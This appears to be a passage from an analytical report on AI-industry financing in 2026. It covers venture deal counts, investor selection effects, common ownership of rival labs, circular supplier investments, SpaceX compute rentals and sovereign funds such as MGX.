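The third quarter was also better for young companies. Safe Superintelligence raised $5 billion, tying with Databricks, a data software company, for the largest round. Five of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more were less than about four years old, and half of all the money went to companies founded since 2022. Most common among the eight were frontier AI labs and data centre companies. Some private investors may have turned to the next group of labs as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, but one quarter is not much evidence of a shift.

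#### The number of deals

Reports of a sharp fall in the number of deals need some care, because databases often add small deals months late and the newest quarter nearly always looks weak beside older ones. *US AI megadeals drive global VC to USD $331 billion* (Bacudo, 2026) used KPMG's data to report a fall from 10,097 deals in the last quarter of 2025 to 8,464 in the first quarter of 2026, or 16 percent. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q4 2025* (2026) had originally counted 7,981 deals for the earlier quarter. Deals therefore rose 6 percent when the first counts for each quarter are compared, and the counts since then have been almost flat.

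The same delay may explain part of the 23 percent fall in deal count for the year reported in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). For the United States, PitchBook adds an estimate of deals it hasn't yet found, which brings the count to 9,646 in the first half and 5,012 in the third quarter, well ahead of the 2025 pace. The number of US companies raising venture money for the first time was also on course for a record.

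#### Whose money "venture funding" counts

These totals all include money from investors other than venture funds, so they don't measure how much venture funds invested. PitchBook counts the whole of any round in which a startup sells shares to outside investors, who can include chip companies, banks and sovereign funds. Crunchbase's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic include money from all investors. OpenAI's $122 billion counts in full, although most of it came from strategic investors.

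US venture funds could have supplied only a small part of the $515.8 billion that US startups raised in the first nine months of 2026, even though funds can also spend money raised in earlier years. The funds themselves raised $108.5 billion in the same period, less than OpenAI announced in one round.

PitchBook-NVCA also reports that rounds with at least one corporate investor were worth $330 billion in the first half, a total that includes the money other investors put into those rounds. There is no public breakdown of how much venture funds themselves put into large labs and how much into research startups. The 43 percent share is better evidence about technology companies and large institutions than about traditional venture firms.

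### Good investors and good companies choose each other

Venture firms promote their past successes, and founders of research startups often want backers who have funded other famous companies. But successful firms do better partly because they get to invest in more promising companies, not only because their backing helps those companies succeed.

Morten Sørensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007) uses a two-sided matching model to study venture capital, where investors and founders choose each other. Founders with several offers tend to accept the most experienced investor, who tends to pick the most promising company. Less experienced investors then choose from the remaining companies. Promising companies therefore end up with experienced investors even if those investors do nothing after investing.

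**Example: a record without any skill at helping**

Suppose strong startups succeed 50 percent of the time and weaker ones 20 percent of the time, no matter who funds them. If a famous firm attracts all the strong startups and a little-known firm funds the rest, the famous firm will have a success rate of 50 percent and the little-known firm will have a rate of 20 percent. But moving a weaker startup to the famous firm would not improve its chances.

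Comparing two venture firms' records can't separate the effect of the investor from the quality of the companies. To estimate what an investor adds, Sørensen used the other companies and investors in the market. A startup of a given quality may get a top investor when few stronger startups are looking for money, and a less experienced one when there are many. Those other startups affect who funds the company but shouldn't directly affect how good it is.

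He found that companies with more experienced investors were more likely to go public, partly because the investors helped them and partly because the investors had picked better companies. Selection explained almost twice as much of the difference as help did. If experienced investors' companies went public 15 percentage points more often, for instance, close to 10 points would come from selection and a little over 5 from the investors' help.

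These estimates come from twentieth-century venture deals and may not carry over exactly to companies that spend billions on compute. A fund's advice on hiring or sales seems less valuable to a lab that mainly needs chips, but an investor's reputation may help more when each round has to attract dozens of other investors.

David Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) suggests that founders value an investor's reputation. Hsu compared offers made to startups that had received several, and found that founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputed investor, and that such investors paid 10 to 14 percent less for their shares. Founders may accept the lower price in exchange for real help, a signal that attracts customers and later investors, or both.

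Investors' skill is especially hard to judge when they back famous founders. Ilya Sutskever could choose among investors before Safe Superintelligence had anything to sell, and so could David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo before he founded Ineffable. Their reputations also attract researchers and suppliers. If one of these companies succeeds, its early backers may deserve some credit for choosing it, but many other firms would have invested if the founder had let them.

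Outsiders often take it as a good sign when an investor buys again in a company's next round, and sometimes it is, because the investor knows the company from the inside. But the investor also benefits from a high price in the new round, which raises the paper value of its earlier shares. A round in which a new investor sets the price and existing owners follow is therefore better evidence of the company's worth than one that existing owners lead.

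Success also gives a venture firm better companies to choose from. A firm that owned part of OpenAI early becomes more attractive to the next famous founder, who may then do well for the same reasons. A small early advantage, possibly due to luck, can turn into a long record of success. A pension fund choosing a venture firm may not care whether the firm succeeds by picking well, helping its companies or being invited into good deals, as long as the success continues. The difference matters a great deal to a founder who is asked to accept a lower valuation in exchange for a famous backer.

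### Why funds now back rivals

Venture firms traditionally avoided investing in direct competitors. An investor with a board seat learns a company's plans and problems, and founders didn't want that person advising a rival. A firm that ignored the custom risked losing future deals. In 2020 Sequoia Capital decided that Finix, a payments startup it had invested in, competed with Stripe, which Sequoia had backed for years. Sequoia gave up its $21 million investment and Finix kept the money.

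Reuters reported in October 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity and the workplace search company Glean. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later denied in sworn testimony that there was a general ban on backing rivals. He said that investors with continuing access to confidential information would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors, meaning investments that involve taking part in running the company.

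Whatever the exact terms were, investors still backed competing labs. Sequoia has backed OpenAI since 2021 and has also invested in xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic named Sequoia among the investors in its February 2026 round. Sequoia and Lightspeed, another venture firm, led Ineffable's first round together. Andreessen Horowitz has backed OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines.

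The concentration of returns explains much of the change. If one or two AI companies produce most of a decade's profits, a fund that picked the wrong one may do badly even if everything else in its portfolio succeeds. Owning stakes in several rivals reduces that risk, because a loss on one lab matters little if another gains tenfold.

Investing in rival companies also creates less of a conflict when the stakes are small. A firm that owns 20 percent of a young company and sits on its board can harm it by helping a competitor, but one that owns a fraction of a percent of Anthropic probably has no board seat and may learn little more than other shareholders. The large labs also need so much money that excluding everyone who owns shares in a rival would leave them with fewer investors. And they now sell so many products that almost any AI company could count as a competitor. Glean seemed out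 of place on OpenAI's list in 2024, when OpenAI mostly sold a chatbot, but the two now compete for business customers.

Founders of small startups have more reason to worry. Ineffable's lead investors, for example, own shares in much larger companies that could copy its methods. A confidentiality agreement can stop an investor from passing on documents, but a partner will still remember what she heard in a meeting. A startup can ask that the partner on its board stay out of the firm's other AI investments. Large firms may have enough partners to do this, although the partners usually still share in the profits of the same fund.

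### What shared owners could change

Economists call it common ownership when the same investor holds shares in competing companies. In the simplest theory, each company tries to maximise its own profit and ignores its rivals' losses, but a common owner wants those losses taken into account. If a price cut earns one lab $1 billion and costs the other $1.5 billion, an investor with 2 percent of each gains $20 million and loses $30 million, so she would prefer no price cut.

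The theory predicts weaker rivalry if managers take such owners' interests into account. Labs might charge more, poach fewer customers and avoid duplicating each other's research. They might also share more of what they learn, since the owner benefits whichever lab uses an idea. In theory, the effect on research could go either way, because Ángel López and Xavier Vives showed in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (2019) that common ownership can raise research spending when companies learn enough from each other's work.

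How strong the effect is depends on who controls the company. A standard formula gives the weight that company A puts on a dollar of company B's profit:

weight = sum of (each shareholder's votes in A × share of B's profits) ÷ sum of (each shareholder's votes in A × share of A's profits)

**Example: a large lab and a startup**

Suppose the founders of a large lab have 50 percent of its votes, 20 percent of its profits and no shares in its rival. A venture fund has 1 percent of the votes and profits in each lab, and the other shareholders are too small to matter. The weight the lab gives to its rival's profits is 0.0001 ÷ 0.1001, or about 0.001, so it treats a dollar of its rival's losses like a tenth of a cent of its own.

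If two startups each have a founder who owns 60 percent of the company, and the same fund owns 20 percent of both, the weight is 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 0.1, so a dollar of the rival's losses counts as ten cents.

The price cut described above would go ahead in both cases, because only a weight above two-thirds would stop it. Under this formula, common owners change close decisions at startups but almost nothing at a large lab with strong founders, such as Anthropic.

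The formula assumes that managers respond to shareholders in proportion to their votes. This may overstate an investor's influence, since founders with a majority can ignore everyone else, or understate it, since an investor with few votes may have influence because the company will need her money again.

Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether common ownership reduces competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared owners raised US airline ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent on the average route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined that link in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* and found that it came from airlines' market shares, which form part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the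 airlines.

Venture-backed drug companies are a closer comparison. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor studied startups that shared a venture investor and were working on competing drugs. When one startup pulled ahead, the common investor tended to hold back the lagging one, for example by withholding money. This reduced duplicated research but also left fewer attempts at the same problem. The same seems plausible for research startups with similar plans and the same lead investor. If one makes progress, the investor may decline to fund the other's next round, and a lab without revenue can't operate for long without new funding.

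A single venture fund can't control OpenAI or Anthropic by threatening to stop investing, because neither would run out of money without it. The two labs share several investors but show no obvious restraint in competing with each other, and their compute spending has been growing three- to fourfold a year. They might have competed even harder with separate owners, but there is little reason to think so, because the shared investors hold small stakes without control.

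Some investors other than venture funds have larger overlapping stakes. Sovereign funds also own shares in rival labs, and Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI while selling computing capacity to both.

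## How chip and cloud companies fund their own customers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in AI labs that buy their chips or cloud services. Amazon and Nvidia together pledged about two-thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026, and much of that money will probably come back to them as sales.

### The loop, step by step

The supplier buys shares in a lab, or lends it money that can turn into shares. The lab then spends the money on the supplier's chips or cloud service, often under a contract signed at about the same time. The supplier records the lab's payments as revenue and keeps the shares, which gain value if the lab does well. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, used the term "circular spending" for this in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report on Microsoft's partnership with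 OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

**Example: what a $10 billion stake costs**

A cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on the company's cloud. The company's gross margin is 40 percent, so it spends $6 billion to provide the service, and its stake in the lab costs $6 billion net. If the stake's value falls to $6 billion, the cloud company breaks even, while an ordinary investor who paid $10 billion for the same stake loses 40 percent.

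net cost of stake = investment − (gross margin × amount the lab spends with the supplier)

This assumes the supplier wouldn't have made the sale otherwise. If another customer would have paid the same price for the same chips, the supplier would have earned the $4 billion anyway, and the stake costs the full $10 billion. The loop therefore saves a supplier the most money when it has spare capacity, and little or nothing when chips are scarce.

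Suppliers with higher margins recover more of what they invest in their customers. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70 percent in recent years, so if it invested $10 billion in a lab that spent it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia's net cost would be less than $3 billion. In practice, labs mostly rent Nvidia's chips from cloud companies, and part of the rent pays for buildings and power rather than chips.

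The loop also makes a supplier's accounts look better. Buying shares isn't an expense, so the $10 billion investment doesn't reduce reported profit, while the lab's payments add $10 billion to revenue and $4 billion to gross profit. Gains on the shares can also add to profit. Nolan reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after Anthropic's February round. Those were paper gains, which would shrink if Anthropic's value fell.

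One cloud company has said publicly that separate teams decide on its investments and its cloud contracts. But internal documents that FTC staff read suggest that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

### The main deals

In the early deals, AI labs agreed to spend roughly as much on their investors' clouds as those investors put into the labs. Anthropic's September 2023 contract with Amazon required it to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, AWS, over five years, which matched Amazon's first $4 billion of investment. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the time of the FTC study, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud.

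The labs' spending commitments have since grown much faster than the investments. In April 2026 Amazon said it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity. That spending is about three times the $33 billion Amazon has invested or promised in total, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. At a 40 percent margin, Amazon would earn $40 billion on those sales, more than the total it would have invested.

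The $100 billion commitment may cover only part of the five gigawatts. At Epoch AI's average figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, it would pay for about 1.2 gigawatts over ten years. Amazon's own chips may cost less than that average, but Anthropic would probably have to spend much more than $100 billion to use all five gigawatts for long.

Amazon also got a good price. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion, not counting the new money, when other investors were offering to invest at more than $800 billion. At an $800 billion valuation, the stake Amazon bought for $5 billion would have been worth about $11 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the low price because it needed the chips, which would make the discount part of what it paid for them.

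Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in the same month, with $10 billion due immediately. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic had agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

Microsoft, OpenAI's oldest supplier, has invested in the company since 2019. The FTC study put its total investment at $13.75 billion. In its filings, Microsoft describes $13 billion of that as "funding commitments", and it had paid $11.6 billion of them by September 2025. When OpenAI reorganised the following month, Microsoft held a stake of about 27 percent, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

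Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025 under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The letter never became a binding contract, and Nvidia instead invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round in March. When Amazon invested in the same round, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with AWS by $100 billion over eight years.

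The table separates money that suppliers have paid, or promised without publicly known conditions, from money that depends on later events.

| Investor and lab | Paid, or promised without known conditions | Promised on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | $13 billion, 2023 to April 2026 | Up to $20 billion |
| Google in Anthropic | $2.55 billion by 2024, $10 billion in April 2026 | Up to $30 billion |
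| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $15 billion, November 2025 | None known |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | $13.75 billion, 2019 to October 2024 | None known |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion, March 2026 | None known |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion, March 2026 | $35 billion |

About $85 billion of the $184 billion in the table, or 46 percent, is conditional. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026) describes Amazon's conditions for Anthropic as "certain commercial milestones". Contracts that Anthropic filed before its IPO allow Google to tie its remaining $30 billion to revenue targets (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026). Amazon would release its remaining $35 billion to OpenAI when OpenAI holds its delayed IPO.

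Conditions like these protect the supplier, but they mean a lab can lose funding when it most needs it. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, it could miss Google's targets and lose the funding while it still has to pay for compute. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

A supplier can also lend a lab the money to pay its bills. Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes at 9 percent interest. According to Rijo, the interest compounds, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash as it accrues. If Anthropic drew the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Unlike an investor who bought shares, Broadcom would be owed that money even if Anthropic's value had fallen.

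Nvidia also invests in research startups, usually without disclosing how much. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, had both invested in Safe Superintelligence, which was then mainly using Google's chips. Nvidia joined Thinking Machines' $2 billion first round in 2025 and invested again in March 2026, when the startup agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. At Epoch AI's cost figure, $2 billion would pay for less than three months of that capacity, so Thinking Machines must raise far more money or find many customers to carry out the plan.

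### How the deals shape models

A lab has to write software for the chips it uses. Code written for Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, doesn't run on Amazon's Trainium chips, which have their own software and are available only through AWS. Moving is slow even when a lab wants to. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later.

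At least one cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips by April 2026, and its engineers have worked with Amazon's on future versions. One company in the study estimated that such joint work had given it more performance for the money. The work may also produce chips that suit the large labs' current models better than they suit the unusual model designs that some startups are trying.

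The deals also affect where a lab sells its models. Under at least one partnership, the lab couldn't release a new model through its own service before the partner's cloud had it, or keep a substantially better version for its direct customers. Selling through the partner's cloud gives the lab access to the cloud company's business customers, and more than 100,000 customers now run Claude on AWS. But the lab has less reason to build its own sales channel when its partner must get the same product at the same time.

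Some cloud companies also saw their partner's revenue, customer numbers and plans for future computing needs. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Executives at another decided it made little sense to both pay for a partner's models and develop their own. A partnership can therefore help a cloud company catch up with the lab it invested in, or give it a reason not to try. The second outcome leaves fewer independent developers at the frontier.

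Startups without a partner may have to wait for hardware. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed many chips for short periods but couldn't sign long contracts. Late that year, developers reported waiting months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. An investment from Nvidia may help a startup get chips sooner, but nobody has published allocation data that would show whether it does.

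The FTC staff listed restricted access to computing, the cost of changing suppliers and suppliers' inside information as areas to watch. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and the documents they used went no later than September 2024. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by the US law firm Troutman, described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain because the FTC had produced it under President Biden.

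The large labs have since become less tied to single suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, then had the right to match rival offers until it gave that up in October 2025. The original terms would have ruled out OpenAI's contracts with Amazon. Anthropic has three cloud companies as shareholders and buys from all of them, so it can use one company's offer to bargain with the others. A startup with one supplier-investor and no revenue is in a much weaker position, and the FTC staff's concerns now apply more to startups than to the labs the staff studied.

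### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. The deal included xAI's Grok models and its data centres, and SpaceX now rents much of the data centres' capacity to competing developers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for a site called Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips. Those problems matter most for training one model across several sites, so Colossus 1 could still be useful to a tenant.

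Google signed a similar contract in June. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that it covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. At $920 million a month, the total is about $30 billion, and each chip costs around $11.50 an hour. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an older Nvidia chip. Newer chips, power and other services explain part of the difference, but it also suggests that capacity was scarce. If Reflection AI paid as much per chip, its $150 million a month would rent only about 18,000 chips.

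**Example: how much of the $30 billion is firm**

Google could end the contract if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). From 2027, Google can also leave on 90 days' notice, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026). If it gave notice on 1 January 2027, it would pay for about six months in total, or $5.5 billion, which is less than a fifth of the headline amount.

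Anthropic and Google together pay SpaceX $26 billion a year to rent computing power. Morales (2026) calculated in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* that SpaceX's data centres would bring in more in a year than the whole company earned in 2025 from rockets, Starlink satellite internet and AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the two companies provided more than half of SpaceX's income by November.

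This means that selling compute now competes directly with building models at SpaceX, because it can't train Grok on a chip it rents to Anthropic. Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI, and has told engineers they could be fired for wasting chips. He has also sidelined internal projects such as the image and video generator Grok Imagine.

SpaceX's contracts also differ from the usual loop because its tenants pay mainly with money from their own customers and investors. One tenant, Google, has owned shares in SpaceX since 2015, so in that case the customer is an investor in the supplier.

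### A real shortage, or inflated demand

Defenders of these deals argue that labs need more money than most funds can provide, and that suppliers fill the gap. They also say that a supplier can judge the risk better than a bank can, because it sees how much computing the lab uses, and that it could rent the hardware to someone else if the lab failed. One cloud company in the FTC study made this argument about its own potential losses.

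There is good evidence that the demand is real. Anthropic said in April that growth had strained its infrastructure and made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Google has one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips and still chose to rent more from a competitor.

Critics argue that suppliers are partly funding their own sales. A lab with a supplier's money may order more compute than it would if it had to raise the money from investors who earned nothing from the order. The supplier's higher revenue then supports its share price and helps it borrow to build more.

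Labs differ in how much they need investors' money to pay for compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it almost twice what it spent on compute, so it could have covered that bill without money from Amazon or Google, though not all its other costs. OpenAI looks more dependent. The $45 billion that Nvidia and Amazon pledged without known conditions in March equals about 90 percent of its planned compute spending for 2026, although OpenAI will probably spread the money over several years. At research startups with little revenue, investors pay for nearly all the compute.

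The shortage and the deals may also reinforce each other. In a document that FTC staff quoted, one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. If discounts lead large labs to reserve more than they need, the deals cause some of the shortage that startups face. Anthropic's overloaded service suggests that reserving too much isn't the main cause of the shortage in 2026, but there is little public data on how much reserved capacity labs leave idle.

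### How trouble could spread

The financing isn't safe even though demand today is real, because suppliers are borrowing to build for several more years of growth. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also credited AI investment with supporting global growth.

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the amount in 2025 and around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that these cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. The commitments include leases and guarantees to separate companies that own data centres. These arrangements make it hard for outsiders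 to see who would pay if a project failed.

The $4 trillion figure counts everything that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX owe or might have to pay, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). It is not a forecast of losses, and most of these companies have large profits from other businesses. The figure also covers more than circular financing, since it includes Meta, which mainly builds for itself.

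**Example: one lab fails**

Suppose the lab in the earlier example fails after spending the $10 billion. The cloud company writes off its shares, but it has already earned $4 billion in margin, so its net loss is $6 billion. If it also borrowed $20 billion to build a data centre for the lab's future needs, it must keep repaying that debt while it looks for another tenant.

If only one lab fails, another will probably rent its data center. The cloud company loses much more if customers everywhere spend less on AI than investors expected. Several labs would then miss their targets and lose the funding that depended on them. The labs' suppliers would lose sales just as their stakes in the labs lost value, and they would find few tenants for the empty data centers. Lenders and bondholders who never invested in a lab could lose money too.

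In the week before the Bank's report, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion in market value before prices partly recovered. The Bank found that some hedge funds had worsened the fall by cutting their borrowing, but that little of the disruption had spread to other markets. It warned that in a more severe fall, investors with losses on AI shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

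## What sovereign funds buy and what they ask for

Chip and cloud companies that fund labs get much of their money back as sales, but a sovereign fund usually has nothing to sell to a lab. The fund may only want a profit, but the government behind it may also want data centres at home or permission to import chips. There is good public evidence for all three aims. The government may also want early use of new models or a say in how labs behave, but there is very little public evidence for either.

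### MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investor

MGX has bought more widely than any other sovereign investor. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026), Abu Dhabi conceived the firm in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and MGX now aims to manage more than $100 billion. It started work in 2024 with two founding partners, the state fund Mubadala and the AI and cloud company G42. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and brother of the country's president.

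Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, reports that the firm's $49 billion fund combines Abu Dhabi's money with money from pension funds, large institutions and other sovereign funds in the region. There is no public breakdown of how much each group supplied. The outside money probably limits how far MGX can use the fund to pursue Abu Dhabi's political aims, since a pension fund gains nothing if MGX accepts a poor return for a diplomatic favour.

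MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in the $6.6 billion round that valued the company at $157 billion. It later co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX also joined xAI's $20 billion round. It already owned part of Anthropic when it co-led that company's February 2026 round, and it bought more shares in May and at the IPO.

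MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so like the venture funds that back several labs, it doesn't have to guess which one will win. Semafor reports that MGX's investment chief sees little conflict among the three because he thinks OpenAI is strongest with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. But OpenAI also competes with Anthropic for business customers, so the division is less clear than he suggests.

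MGX told Bloomberg that its unrealised gain on Anthropic was about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, as Varghese reports.

**Example: estimating MGX's stake in Anthropic**

The number of shares MGX owns can be estimated from its gain:

number of shares = gain ÷ (market price − average price paid)

Investors in Anthropic's February round paid about $25 a share, and those in the May round paid about $59. If MGX paid $25 on average, it owned about 277 million shares, or 1.6 percent of the company. If it paid $59, it owned about 524 million, or 3 percent. The smaller stake is more plausible, because the larger one would have cost $31 billion, well over half of MGX's fund.

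With 277 million shares, MGX lost about $2.3 billion of its gain the next day, when the price closed at $88.91.

MGX has also bought companies that own data centres. In July 2026 it and its partners completed their purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a large US operator, from funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie. *Aligned Data Centers sold for $40bn in record deal* (Dina, 2026) calls it the largest data-centre deal ever and reports that the buyers added $5 billion for expansion. *UAE Fund MGX Quietly Becomes One of the Biggest Data Center Financiers* (Kruppa and Gardizy) reports that MGX would be Aligned's biggest shareholder.

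The $40 billion price is an enterprise value, according to Skadden's *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). It includes Aligned's debt, so the buyers paid less than $40 billion for the shares, and MGX paid only part of that. The purchase gives MGX rent from whichever AI companies need data center space, so it depends less on any one lab's success. But the rent would fall if the whole industry needed less compute.

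### Other Gulf funds and Singapore

The table compares MGX with four other state investors. It lists stakes that companies or news outlets have reported, and there may be others.

| Investor | Stakes in large labs | Data-centre projects |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | Aligned and others in the US, a planned campus in France |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Anthropic, xAI | A $20 billion venture between its AI subsidiary and the investor Brookfield |
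| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | SpaceX, through xAI | 2,200 megawatts planned in Saudi Arabia |
| GIC, Singapore | Anthropic | None known to be tied to its stake |
| Temasek, Singapore | Anthropic | A share in the partnership that helped buy Aligned |

QIA invested in xAI in December 2024 and in Anthropic in September 2025. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA bought more of Anthropic in May 2026. Like MGX, QIA holds stakes in rival labs, but on a smaller scale.

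Saudi Arabia invests in AI mainly through HUMAIN, an AI company backed by the country's Public Investment Fund. Hancock (2026) reports in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* that HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI in February, shortly before SpaceX acquired xAI, and that HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. Three months earlier, HUMAIN and xAI had announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, building it would cost about $19 billion, more than six times HUMAIN's investment. The timing suggests that Saudi Arabia wanted the data centre as well as the shares, but no published contract makes one depend on the other.

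Singapore's two funds, GIC and the state-owned investment company Temasek, look much more like ordinary investors. The government can spend up to half of their expected long-term returns in its annual budget, which gives it a reason to care about profit. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GIC's early investment in Anthropic was worth roughly 15 times its cost after the IPO. There is no public sign that Singapore asked Anthropic for anything besides a financial return.

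Gulf funds have also lost money on technology. PIF and Mubadala were major investors in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which raised $93 billion and backed WeWork, an office-rental company that later went bankrupt. Hancock notes that analysts at the time criticised Gulf funds for speculating in Silicon Valley instead of buying safer assets. The funds' current strategy looks wise after the gains of 2026, though much of the profit is still unrealised.

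### Chips and data centres in exchange for investment

The UAE wants to become a major site for AI computing, but the chips it needs require a US export licence. The exchange of Emirati investment for American chips is the best-documented link between state money and AI development.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a general framework for chip exports that sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could import. The UAE was in the middle group. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that it did not replace it. Governments then had to negotiate with Washington individually.

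The UAE and the United States announced their AI Acceleration Partnership the same month. It included a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of capacity. In return, the UAE promised to strengthen its controls against the diversion of chips to other countries, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. Woodward and Rogoyski write that, in exchange for the deal, the UAE accepted US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

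Such conditions had a precedent in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that both governments backed. G42 had already said it was removing Chinese equipment and selling its Chinese investments. The limits evidently don't cover every purchase of shares, since the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, another state fund, was among the main investors in the Chinese lab MiniMax's listing in January 2026.

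**Example: how many chips the campus needs**

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary version of the agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. Each chip would draw about 1.8 kilowatts before cooling, or about 900 megawatts for a year's imports. At that rate, filling a five-gigawatt campus would take five to six years.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's allocation would draw only about 63 megawatts.

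G42 is developing the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The campus's first project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. Hancock reported in June 2026 that the first 200 megawatts were due to open by the end of the year. The first Nvidia chips for the campus had arrived in May, a year after the agreement. Filling 200 megawatts would take about 110,000 chips, around three times as many as the November authorisation allowed G42.

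Hancock puts the cost of the entire campus at around $30 billion. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion, so $30 billion is probably closer to the cost of the first gigawatt.

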